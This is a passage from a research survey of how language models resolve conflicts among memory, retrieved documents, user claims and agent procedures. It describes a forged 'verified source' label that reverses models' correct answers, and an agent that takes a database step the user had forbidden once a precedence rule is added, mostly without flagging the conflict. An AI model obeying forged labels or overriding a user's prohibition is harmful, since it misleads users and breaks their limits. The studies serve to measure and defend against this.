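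Language models seem to store information about whether a fact can change over time. *MuLan* (2024), an early study, found this information by training simple classifiers on the models' internal representations. It is less clear how it affects a model's response to a document that contradicts it. MuLan and DynamicQA, a dataset that also separates changeable facts from fixed ones, led to opposite conclusions about whether changeable facts are easier to update from a document, and *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examined the two together. *When Facts Change* (2026) found that small models rarely detect a conflict between an old fact and a new one, while large models detect it but do not act on their own judgement of whether the fact can change.

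Some developers avoid relying on that judgement by building the rule into the software around the model. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, did this for an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many sessions and keeps notes about its user. Each note has a strength between 0 and 1 that fades with time. When a new note arrives, GPT-4o mini compares it with similar old ones and decides whether they are compatible, contradict each other or overlap. If an old note contradicts the new one, the program multiplies its strength by

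exp(−ρ × d)

where d is the difference in age as a share of a fixed period, up to a maximum of 1, and ρ sets how harshly the program treats old notes. If ρ were 1, a contradicted note from at least one full period earlier would keep 37% of its strength. The program eventually deletes notes that become too weak.

Wei and colleagues planted 4,075 conflicts in simulated conversations covering 30 days. The system chose the right way to handle 87% of updates, such as a changed preference, but only 66% of outright contradictions. Mem0, an existing memory system, reached 85% and 62%, so the advantage was modest. The rule favours the later note, so it suits a user who has moved house but not one who mistypes an address the day after giving the right one.

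### Documents and users

Models also have to weigh claims from different sources, most commonly retrieved documents and the user's remarks. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two sources in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. The researchers wrote short statements naming a right or wrong answer and attributed the same statement sometimes to a user and sometimes to a document. Some prompts contained both a user's statement and a document's.

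They then estimated how much a correct statement from each channel improved the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o on the mathematics questions, a correct document multiplied the odds by 2.57 and a correct user by 1.18, so the user had 0.46 times the influence of the document. Documents had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, but the average ratio was about 0.9, so the preference was usually slight. It nearly disappeared when GPT-4o wrote statements that referred to the details of the question.

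The preference seems to come partly from post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In the Llama models, users had 1.19 times as much influence as documents before this stage and 0.85 times as much after it. In the Qwen3 models, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards deference to authoritative sources.

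Such deference is of little use if the model can't tell a good document from a bad one. On average, the models accepted 90% of corrections from documents but kept only 31% of their own right answers when a document contradicted them. They accepted 87% of corrections from users and kept 41% of their right answers when a user contradicted them. For a school mathematics problem, a model has no good reason to go by the source, since it can work out the answer itself.

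Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on a mixture of right and wrong statements from both the user and the document. Qwen3 8B then kept 67% of its right answers instead of 18%, but it accepted 65% of corrections instead of 92%. Llama 3 8B changed in the same way. When the user and the document disagreed, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 60% to 74%, so the trade-off was worthwhile on this test. But the models had mainly learned to trust outside information less, much as models did in the training studies that weigh text against memory.

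### An agent's memory and its written procedures

A ranking of sources can also fail because neither source deserves to come first. Many agents work with notes on the user's habits as well as written procedures from the developer, and the software often puts both in the same part of the input without saying which takes precedence. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, built 52 scenarios in which the two contradict each other. They cover four kinds of conflict:

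- **Factual**: the notes name one server for installing a program, and the procedure names another.
- **Format**: the user likes one-sentence confirmations, and the procedure demands a report of at least 300 words.
- **Procedural**: the user clears the cache with one command, and the procedure requires a different one.
- **Permission**: the user has forbidden changes to a database without approval, and the procedure orders them at once.

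Pandey argues that any fixed ranking would produce a defective agent. An agent that always followed procedures over memory could not adapt to its user, while one that always followed memory might ignore a security update because the user once did things differently.

Three open models went through each scenario three times in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the notes came right before the task. In the second, the procedure did. The third kept the order of the first but added a rule that the procedure must take absolute precedence. The table shows how often the models followed the procedure in each condition, excluding runs with no clear winner.

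| Conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 52%, 69%, 41% | 81%, 90%, 87% | 88%, 97%, 100% |
| Format | 39%, 21%, 65% | 32%, 15%, 83% | 87%, 87%, 97% |
| Procedural | 48%, 76%, 36% | 84%, 91%, 92% | 94%, 100%, 100% |
| Permission | 77%, 95%, 92% | 97%, 97%, 97% | 28%, 23%, 90% |

Each figure comes from at most 39 runs, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. Still, all six results for factual and procedural conflicts moved towards the procedure when it came last. The models were responding partly to position, which has nothing to do with authority. Format conflicts moved the other way in both Llama models, and Pandey has no explanation for this.

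The explicit rule mostly worked for the two more capable models, although Llama 3.3 70B still broke it in 17% of format conflicts. The smallest model broke it in more than half of the factual and procedural conflicts.

The rule had its largest effect where it could do the most harm, when the user had forbidden an irreversible step. GPT-OSS 20B usually refused to take the step without the rule but took it in 90% of the runs with the rule, which doesn't mention safety or permissions. A developer might well add such a rule to settle trivial disagreements about server names. The user would probably not find out until later, because the model gave no sign of a contradiction in 89% of all runs.

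### Biased rankings and forged labels

The main objection to going by the source is that any fixed ranking will sometimes be systematically wrong. Schuster and colleagues accept this. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that a member of a marginalised group may know more about the group's situation than the official account includes. They therefore describe the models' ranking without recommending it. Ranking by type of source can also overlook expertise. A rule that puts newspapers above individuals would favour the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* over the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on atomic submarines, although Americans in a 1951 experiment found Oppenheimer more credible.

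A ranking of sources can also be exploited, because a forger can put a trusted source's label on a false document. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked models trivia questions they could answer correctly, then added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note didn't name the source or offer any evidence. In seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers.

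Much of this was due to the wording of the label. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had the smallest effect and the "verified" version had the largest. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure" of the wrong answer was less persuasive than the "verified" source. This gap is much wider than the slight preference for documents that Li and colleagues measured, probably because their statements were not described as checked.

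Developers already train models not to agree with users too readily, and this training might also protect against false sources. Kumar and Chopra looked for a shared mechanism inside the open models. They compared the average internal activity with and without each kind of note to get one pattern for sources and another for users. They then removed one pattern at a time while the model answered. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the models gave the wrong answer.

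| Model | Pattern removed | False claim from a source | False claim from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user pattern did little against false sources, so a model that has learned to disagree with its users may still accept a forged label. The two patterns are not fully separate, however, since removing the source pattern in OLMo 3.1 helped against false users as much as removing the user pattern did.

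A related intervention removes a general pattern for authority. It cut how often Qwen3.5 followed a false source on trivia questions from 43% to 5%. Three other models improved by 16 to 30 points, and Gemma 4 hardly changed. But Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source, which models would need to do when two claims are equally plausible.

The label is safer if it comes from somewhere the forger can't edit. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each document a reliability weight based on the source type recorded in the database, and multiplies the document's relevance score by that weight before any documents reach the model. For example, if a forum post has a relevance score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, its final score is 0.45. An official page with a relevance score of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9 ranks higher,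 at 0.63. The test of this method assumes that the database correctly identifies the low-quality documents, so it does not cover a forger who gets a false article onto a respected site.

Someone also has to choose how much weight each credibility criterion gets. *ConflictRAG* scores credibility with a statistical method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sources differ more, and this outperformed hand-written rules by 7.1%. However, the criterion on which sources differ most may not be the one that best predicts the truth.

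Public information services can avoid the problem by letting the model search only a collection that people have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the trade-off. A curated collection can't cover every question, while the open web has material on almost anything but its quality varies. Better citation doesn't remove this trade-off, because a model can accurately cite an untrustworthy page.

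## The view that the model should report the disagreement

A model can tell the user that two claims conflict even when it can't determine which is true. After reading the altered passage about World War I, it could answer, "The passage names Taiwan, but I remember Germany." In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that a model should notice the conflict, locate the disputed claim, and give both the answer from its memory and the answer from the document, rather than rely on either source alone. The user can then decide between them.

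Their reason is that the right choice depends on information the model often lacks, such as whether the facts have changed or someone has tampered with the document. On matters of opinion there may be no right answer. A decoding method that is given the same probabilities in the football and Taiwan examples has to get one of them wrong, whereas a model that gives both answers includes the right one each time.

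### Noticing, locating and reporting

To test these abilities, Wang and colleagues had a language model list 20 subjects, 10 fields in each subject and 50 items in each field, such as neural networks under artificial intelligence. Removing duplicates left 9,083 items, which the tested models could probably describe because a model had listed them. The tested model then wrote about 50 words on each item, and the researchers treated this text as the model's memory.

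A program made a conflicting copy of each text. If it found a suitable name, date or number, it used entity substitution, replacing that detail with one from another text on the same subject (3,080 items). Otherwise it used entity shuffling, which put the description of one concept under the name of another (6,003 items). Conflicts made by entity shuffling were easier for the models to detect.

There were three tasks:

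- **Noticing**: the model reads its own text or the altered copy and says whether it conflicts with what it knows.
- **Locating**: the model also gets a question, which may or may not concern the altered detail, and says whether the text conflicts with its knowledge on that point.
- **Reporting**: the model reads the altered copy and answers a question about the altered detail twice, once from the text and once from its own knowledge.

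The first two tasks use the F1 score, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model reports. The highest score is 1. These are the results for GPT-3.5, where "self-ask" means that the model first asks and answers smaller questions.

| Prompt | Noticing (F1) | Locating (F1) | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.25 | 0.24 | 3% |
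| Question with worked examples | 0.52 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Self-ask | 0.65 | 0.62 | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues' own prompts | 0.80 | 0.54 | 57% |

With only the question, GPT-3.5 almost never reported a conflict where there was none, but it detected just 14% of the altered texts. The researchers' four-step prompt told it to recall what it knew about the item, pick out the sentences it could check against that knowledge, judge those one by one, and then judge the rest. With this prompt it detected 73% of the altered texts, though a general request to reason step by step did almost as well, with an F1 score of 0.78. F1 drops sharply when a model misses many conflicts. If half of the texts are altered, a program that labelled every text a conflict would score 0.67, higher than any of the other prompts in the table.

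Wang and colleagues' prompt for locating conflicts did worse than self-ask. It had GPT-3.5 answer the question from memory, find sentences in the text that answered it, and compare the two answers. About 28% of the conflicts reported this way were false alarms, compared with 10% for self-ask. Wang and colleagues think self-ask did better because its intermediate answers narrowed the search, and they suggest that instructions may be of limited use for this task. Their prompt probably also did worse because it relies on the model giving the same answer from memory that it gave in its 50-word text. If the model answered differently, or only in different words, the comparison would show a conflict even in an unaltered text.

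However, the gap between the two prompts may not mean much. Human annotators found a perfectly clear conflict in only 83.5% of the locating items they checked. Rewording the question to ask whether the text was "consistent" with the model's knowledge, instead of whether it conflicted, lowered the score with worked examples from 0.54 to 0.14.

In the reporting task, GPT-3.5 usually gave a single answer unless the prompt included examples or further instructions. The most successful prompt told it to rely "solely" on one source, "disregard" the other, and repeat the question between the two answers. GPT-4 reached 66% with one of the older prompts. Fine-tuning helped more with noticing and locating conflicts. After training on political science items, GPT-3.5 scored 0.95 for noticing conflicts in geology items and 0.75 for locating them, although a program had generated the conflicts in both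 subjects in the same way.

### Disagreement among many passages

Retrieved passages can also disagree with one another. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) studied question-answering models that read up to 100 passages at once. They wanted these models to tell users about conflicting answers, or at least to abstain from giving a single one.

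Models trained with more passages per question relied less on memory. When the researchers replaced the answer in every passage, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 14.1% for a model trained on one passage per question and 3.6% for a model trained on 100. The single passage contained the right answer for 49% of the questions, and the 100 passages contained it for 89%, so the second model could usually find the answer in the passages and learned to copy it.

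Memory became important again when the passages disagreed. When half of the relevant passages were altered at random, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. Chen and colleagues concluded that it used memory to break ties. The model also ignored most of the passages. About 17 contained the answer on average, but when the researchers altered all of these except the one the model attended to most, it still gave the original answer more often than the substitute (41% against 33%).

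A model should become less confident as its evidence becomes more contradictory, but low confidence was a poor sign of conflict. On Natural Questions, the model's confidence in the correct answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the relevant passages were altered, and in 52% when all of them were. On TriviaQA, it fell in 62% to 74% of cases.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this with a calibrator, a small separate classifier that decides whether the system should answer or abstain. They trained it on pairs of examples with the same question, one with passages that agreed, where the system should answer, and one with passages that conflicted, where it should abstain. The conflicts came from swapped names, different readings of an ambiguous question, or Wikipedia pages from 2018 and 2021. The table shows how accurate each calibrator was on each kind of conflict.

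| Training examples | Swapped names | Ambiguous questions | Outdated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Swapped names | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Outdated pages | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

Always abstaining would be right on half of the examples, so the very low scores suggest that a pair counts only if the calibrator gets both examples right. Training on swapped names almost solved the problem for swapped names but did little for the other two kinds. Training on ambiguous questions helped much more with outdated pages than training on swapped names did, and used about a seventh as many examples, but the outdated-page test had only 55 questions.

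### Choosing an answer or summarising both sides

Abstaining is unhelpful if careful reading would settle the conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* therefore divides the six types of conflict in its dataset, ContextConflict, into three where the model has to find the correct answer and three where it has to write a balanced summary.

| Type | Conflicting evidence | What the model should do |
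|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A true finding that metformin reduces lung scarring in mice, and two false ones that it doesn't | Give the true answer |
| Inferential | Seven statements that bear on whether a Czech choral conductor loved music | Answer "uncertain" |
| Temporal | A researcher's links to two universities at different times, with a question about 2030 | Name the university for that year |
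| Ambiguity | A musician and a rugby league player, both called Peter Cusack | Describe both men |
| Granularity | A diagnosis of a broad syndrome and one of the specific germ behind it | Explain that both can be right |
| Perspective | Arguments for and against a longer school day | Present every side without favouring one |

In about 30% of the 5,781 items, GPT-5 wrote some of the evidence or added dates. The other 70% keep the text of existing datasets, but that text isn't always natural. The two Peter Cusacks, for example, come from a synthetic dataset.

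GPT-5 answered 43.6% of the inferential questions correctly, 61.5% of the misinformation questions and 68.0% of the temporal ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the inferential questions (44.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B scored below 28% on all three types. Some of the errors may be in the expected answers rather than the models' responses. The question about 2030 asks which university the researcher "attended", but the expected answer comes from a news report about his 14 years at Macquarie University, where he seems more likely to have worked than studied.

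For the summaries, the study measures how evenly a model uses its sources. A small separate model calculates how much more probable each source makes the summary, both alone and when added to the other sources. Suppose source A raises the log-probability by 0.8 alone and by 0.5 when B is already included, an average of 0.65, while B raises it by 0.5 and 0.2, an average of 0.35. A then has 65% of the influence and B has 35%. With two sources, the balance score is the larger share minus the smaller, or 30 in this case. A score of 0 means equal use, and 100 means the summary draws on only one source.

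GPT-5 scored 20 on granularity, 26 on ambiguity and 30 on perspective. The measure's scores matched those of two human raters about as well as the raters' scores matched each other. But it measures how a summary uses its sources, and a summary can use them equally without mentioning that they disagree. For example, a summary that described the two Peter Cusacks, a musician and a rugby player, as one person might get a perfect score.

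Much of the imbalance came from the preference for earlier evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of ambiguous cases, the first source had 69% of the influence. When the researchers shuffled the order, whichever source came first still had 59%, so the content of the sources can't explain most of the effect.

The researchers reduced this preference by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. They recorded the activity after the model read each source alone, averaged it, and compared the average with the activity after the model read all the sources together. Adding the difference at each step moved the model towards the average. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal questions and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential ones. Its balance score for ambiguity, where lower is better, fell from 41.5 to 30.8. GPT-OSS 20B gained 10 points on inferential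 questions but only 1 on temporal ones, and its granularity summaries became slightly less balanced. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT-5.

The study also reports that models represent conflicts internally even when they handle them badly. Simple classifiers could usually identify from Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity whether its sources conflicted. However, the researchers made most of the examples without conflicts by removing sources, so the classifiers may partly have detected shorter inputs.

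### How often models admit to a conflict

Models seldom abstain, even when they have the option. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that had no answer, rested on a false premise or otherwise did not warrant a definite reply. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them 24% worse on average. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their tests of conflicting invented facts, most of the 13 models still chose a side in most cases. Naming the sources had little effect on how often the models abstained.

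Whether a model abstains can also depend on the kind of information in conflict. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to compute a value from two contradictory specifications. GPT-5 nano answered "uncertain" in about 17% of trials, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so less often. GPT-5 nano abstained frequently when both specifications were written descriptions or formal rules, but rarely when one consisted of input-output examples.

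On tax problems with contradictory facts, *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 never abstained, GPT-5.2 abstained 7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained 43% of the time. GPT-5 mini abstained only about 1% of the time when solving the problems, yet it could name the same contradictions when asked to check the input. The researchers therefore ran a separate check alongside the solver and let it overrule the solver's answer. The system then abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory problems, while its accuracy on sound problems fell by at most 5.1 points.

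A model can also report conflicts that don't exist. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested models on a set of questions with reversed family facts. Seven open models that answered without reasoning detected at most 50% of the contradictions and called up to 30% of the consistent contexts contradictory. GPT-5 and other models that used reasoning detected 47% to 60% of the contradictions and raised false alarms at most 2% of the time.

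A model writing a report can't just select "uncertain" as its answer. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such longer answers by splitting them into single claims and checking each claim against every document. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. Hedging can prevent this, because a document counts as support if it backs any part of the claim. For example, "Everyone should get vaccinated" is contested if some documents recommend vaccination for everyone and others list medical exceptions, but both groups support a version that mentions the exceptions.

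In reports on disputed topics, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were contested, as were 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Detailed instructions to hedge and name sources lowered the figure by only 1 point for GPT-5.4 Mini and raised it by 2 points for Qwen3-32B. This is partly due to the measure, because if a report states one source's view in one sentence and the opposing view in the next, the program may count two contested claims even though the reader learns about the disagreement.

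Showing the model the conflicts in its own answer worked better than a general instruction to attend to the evidence. On TruthfulQA, with ten web search results per question, this feedback raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while the general instruction raised it to 86.8%. When a conflict was detected, the feedback corrected 74% of the wrong answers and made 3% of the right ones wrong. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but it changed its answer after the feedback pointed to several authoritative-looking pages that said chewing it was illegal.

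### False balance and the burden on users

The main objection to this view, illustrated by the chewing gum case, is that reporting a disagreement gives both claims some standing, even if one is plainly false. A model that tells a pupil that sources differ on whether the United States fought Germany or Taiwan is open about its evidence but makes a settled fact look doubtful. Someone who wanted to cast doubt on a fact would only need to get a contradiction into the search results.

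Reporting every conflict would also give users a lot of work, and people often ask a model because they don't want to compare sources themselves. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that searches return contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even when they are unambiguous. In *First Impressions* (2026), 89.3% of participants felt they had enough information when an AI summary agreed with user reviews, compared with 80.6% when the two conflicted.

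In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), people who answered questions from two conflicting sources found it easier to decide which one to trust when they also received background checks on the sources. Their average difficulty rating fell from 2.88 to 1.95. A model that reports a conflict could therefore add what it knows about who made each claim.

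People seem to mind balance less than the objection suggests, at least on political values. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 for answers that argued for the participant's own side and below 0.5 for answers that argued for the other side. Balanced answers with a paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side.

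Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones. When they disliked a balanced answer, they complained more often that it was unclear or falsely balanced. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." The loss of approval was also much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues chose questions of value rather than fact, so their results don't show that people would accept a balanced answer about Germany and Taiwan.

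### A different response for each kind of conflict

Supporters of reporting can reply that a model should present both sides only when the conflict calls for it. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, turned this idea into a test called CONFLICTS. They collected 458 questions from existing datasets, each with about nine Google search results or other web pages on average. Two annotators sorted each case by the kind of conflict and settled their differences through discussion, and then a third reviewed the case.

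Each kind of conflict has a prescribed response. The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, gave that response with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that told it the kind of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgement in 89 of the 100 examples the researchers checked.

| Kind of conflict | Questions | Prescribed response | Ordinary prompt | Told the kind |
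|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 78% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the different views neutrally | 36% | 88% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Give the current or verified answer | 74% | 80% |

For example, sources may name different airports as the world's biggest because some go by area and others by passenger numbers, so the model should explain both measures. Historians do disagree about the origin of the hot dog, so the model should describe the debate. If two pages give different totals for visitors to the International Space Station because one is older, the model should give the newer figure and may mention the older one.

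Gemini often gave only one view or strongly favoured it on disputed questions, and it often hedged needlessly on questions with no conflict or with outdated pages. A general instruction to report disagreements would reduce the first error but could increase the second. When Gemini had to identify the kind of conflict before answering, its score rose from 36% to 73% on disputed questions and fell from 78% to 75% on questions without a conflict.

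Cattan and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024 or 2025. The models could mostly write a suitable answer once the kind of conflict was known, but they were poor at identifying it. The best model identified the right kind for 65% of the questions.

Sorting conflicts by kind can also require a model to decide whether a passage is false, which reporting was supposed to avoid. The model must make that decision before it can treat the Taiwan passage as misinformation instead of as one side of a debate. CONFLICTS provides little evidence on whether models can do this, since the annotators found misinformation in only five of the 458 cases.

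## Whether explicit reasoning about the conflict helps

Telling a forged passage from one side of a real debate takes some reasoning, so the obvious remedy is to have the model write that reasoning out before it answers. The term "reasoning" covers several different methods. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to think step by step but doesn't mention conflicts. Other prompts prescribe steps for handling a conflict, such as Wang and colleagues' four-step prompt for noticing altered texts. A developer can also train a model on examples of reasoning about conflicts, so that it needs no special prompt.

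### Thinking step by step

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, compared prompts written for conflicts with a general request to reason. They took 2,250 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and FEVER (claims to check). They paired each question with its original document and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered by swapping a name, shifting a date, introducing a logical contradiction or adding distracting evidence. People checked 50 examples of each kind of alteration and found a valid conflict in 92%.

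A general request to reason step by step made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 63.0% of the altered items correctly with an ordinary RAG prompt and 63.7% with the request. The same request lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by 3 to 5 points.

*Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already found that step-by-step reasoning barely helped on ConflictBank. On KRE, a set of reading questions with generated explanations supporting a wrong option, it raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 14.5% to 29.5% but left GPT-4o at about 44%. A model asked to reason step by step isn't told to doubt its document, so if it starts from a false statement, it may reason its way to a false answer. Llama's gain on KRE may come from questions that would need several steps even without a conflict.

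Longer reasoning might also give a model more chances to fall back on outdated memories. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, argue that when an updated fact fails to displace the old one, the error spreads into later steps. However, in *MemoReason* (2026), when the people and places in a document were replaced with fictitious ones, models gave the original, remembered answer to only 1.0% to 3.2% of the questions that needed reasoning. Accuracy still fell, seemingly because unfamiliar names make the reasoning itself harder.

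Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better than other models. In *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated factual questions, they coped better with unhelpful documents. But an obviously irrelevant document is easier to dismiss than a well-written false one. All the models also reasoned less when they had documents to read, so a convincing forgery could reduce the reasoning that might expose it.

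### Five steps for a conflict

Chen and colleagues call their own prompt Context-Driven Decomposition. It has the model write out five steps, which would go like this for the Taiwan passage:

1. State the answer that the document implies (Taiwan).
2. State the answer from its own knowledge (Germany).
3. Compare the two answers (they differ).
4. Find the statement behind the difference and judge whether it contradicts established history or science (the United States did not declare war on Taiwan in 1917).
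5. Resolve the conflict and answer (Germany).

The model already has the document in its context at step 2, so its "own" answer may differ from the one it would have given in a closed-book test.

Chen and colleagues also tried a plain warning, instructing the model to use the document but override it where it conflicted with established facts. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the altered items.

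| Prompt | Swapped name | Logical contradiction | Shifted date | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Plain warning | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Five steps | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

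The warning alone accounts for 10.5 of the 15.1 points that separate the five steps from ordinary RAG. The steps add another 8 or 9 points on swapped names and logical contradictions. In the last two rows, all the differences from ordinary RAG on shifted dates and distracting evidence are within the margin of error of about 4 points either way. A swapped name puts the error in a single statement that step 4 can pick out. Distracting evidence may contain no false statement, and a model may not have learned a date well enough to detect a wrong one.

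The gain doesn't come from writing more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the steps with five empty ones of similar length, such as restating the question and listing the names in it, accuracy fell to 40.1%. This is below the score with no document, so the scoring program probably couldn't read some of the answers. Removing single steps is a more informative test. The average was 65.1% without step 4 and 66.0% without step 3, little better than ordinary RAG.

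With no document, Gemini correctly answered 43.7% of the questions in the swapped-name group, as the top row of the table shows. With a falsified document and the five steps, it correctly answered 88.0%. So for at least 44% of these questions, it got the answer right only after reading a text that someone had altered to mislead it. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered documents still contained other evidence for the right answer, and that the scoring may have credited some hedged replies. If so, the steps work partly by making the model look for clues that a careful forger would have removed, such as the Washington Monument in the passage about London.

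Chen and colleagues ran a harsher test with 500 questions from TruthfulQA, in which the model's only document stated a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Gemini got 15.0% right with ordinary RAG and 62.0% with the five steps. The researchers chose the most misleading text they could, so these figures don't show how often a search would return such a page.

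### What the steps cost

On the unaltered documents, the five steps lowered Gemini's accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. A model that can answer fewer than half of the questions on its own will often be wrong at step 2, and at step 4 it may then overrule a document that could have corrected it. At these rates, the five steps produce more right answers than ordinary RAG only if more than about 54% of the documents are false. No sensible search system would return that many false documents, though a developer who fears a deliberate attack might accept the lower accuracy on unaltered documents.

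The prompt also takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RAG. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this by having Gemini first score how strongly the document contradicted its current answer, then using the five steps only when the score exceeded a threshold. This sent 30% of the altered items through the steps and gave an accuracy of 68.5%. Picking 30% of the items at random would have given about 67.5%, so the score did little to identify the items that needed the steps.

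A prompt like this also assumes that the user wants to know what is true. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same passage can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for the text or the model's own knowledge. For example, step 4 is no use to someone who wants a summary of a contract.

### Splitting a long comparison

In Micro-Act, the model determines how closely to examine a conflict by choosing an action on each turn of a loop. It can write down its own knowledge about the question, write out the reasoning that supports either side, check whether two pieces of information contradict each other, or split a check into smaller ones. The loop ends when the model is confident or reaches a turn limit.

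Huo and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions from ConflictBank and KRE. The table shows the share of right answers on ConflictBank, where the model's document supported a wrong option.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.4% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Comparing memory and text side by side | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
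| Writing out its own knowledge first | 15.4% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| Micro-Act | 22.3% | 26.9% | 26.5% | 18.3% |

For the three larger models, more than half of the improvement comes from having the model write out what it knows before answering. Most of the rest depends on splitting the checks. When Huo and colleagues removed splitting, scores on the three kinds of conflict in ConflictBank fell from 25–28% to below 5%. GPT-4o mini split its checks in about 15% of cases when the text was under 100 tokens, and in about 95% when it was over 400.

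However, ConflictBank's questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Micro-Act nearly always stopped the models from following the false text, but it didn't make them good at finding the true answer. The scores on KRE were more encouraging. GPT-4o reached 59.5% with Micro-Act, compared with 55.3% when it wrote out its knowledge first and 43.8% when it answered directly.

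Huo and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on what they call over-rationalization, in which a model finds elaborate reasons why two contradictory claims could both be true. They saw it more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini, and more often in temporal and semantic conflicts than in plain misinformation. But the claims in ConflictBank's temporal and semantic items often are compatible, as with Anne Hathaway's two awards, and a model that says so has reasoned well. They corrected the errors they found in their sample, but this ambiguity comes from how the dataset is built.

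Micro-Act avoided the main drawback of the five steps. When there was no conflict, GPT-4o mini lost less than 2 points with it compared with answering directly. Compared with writing out knowledge first, Micro-Act used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 1.3 times as many output tokens, which added $0.008 and 0.6 seconds to each GPT-4o query. With Micro-Act, two models trained to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode and o3-mini, outperformed GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, by the widest margin on misinformation.

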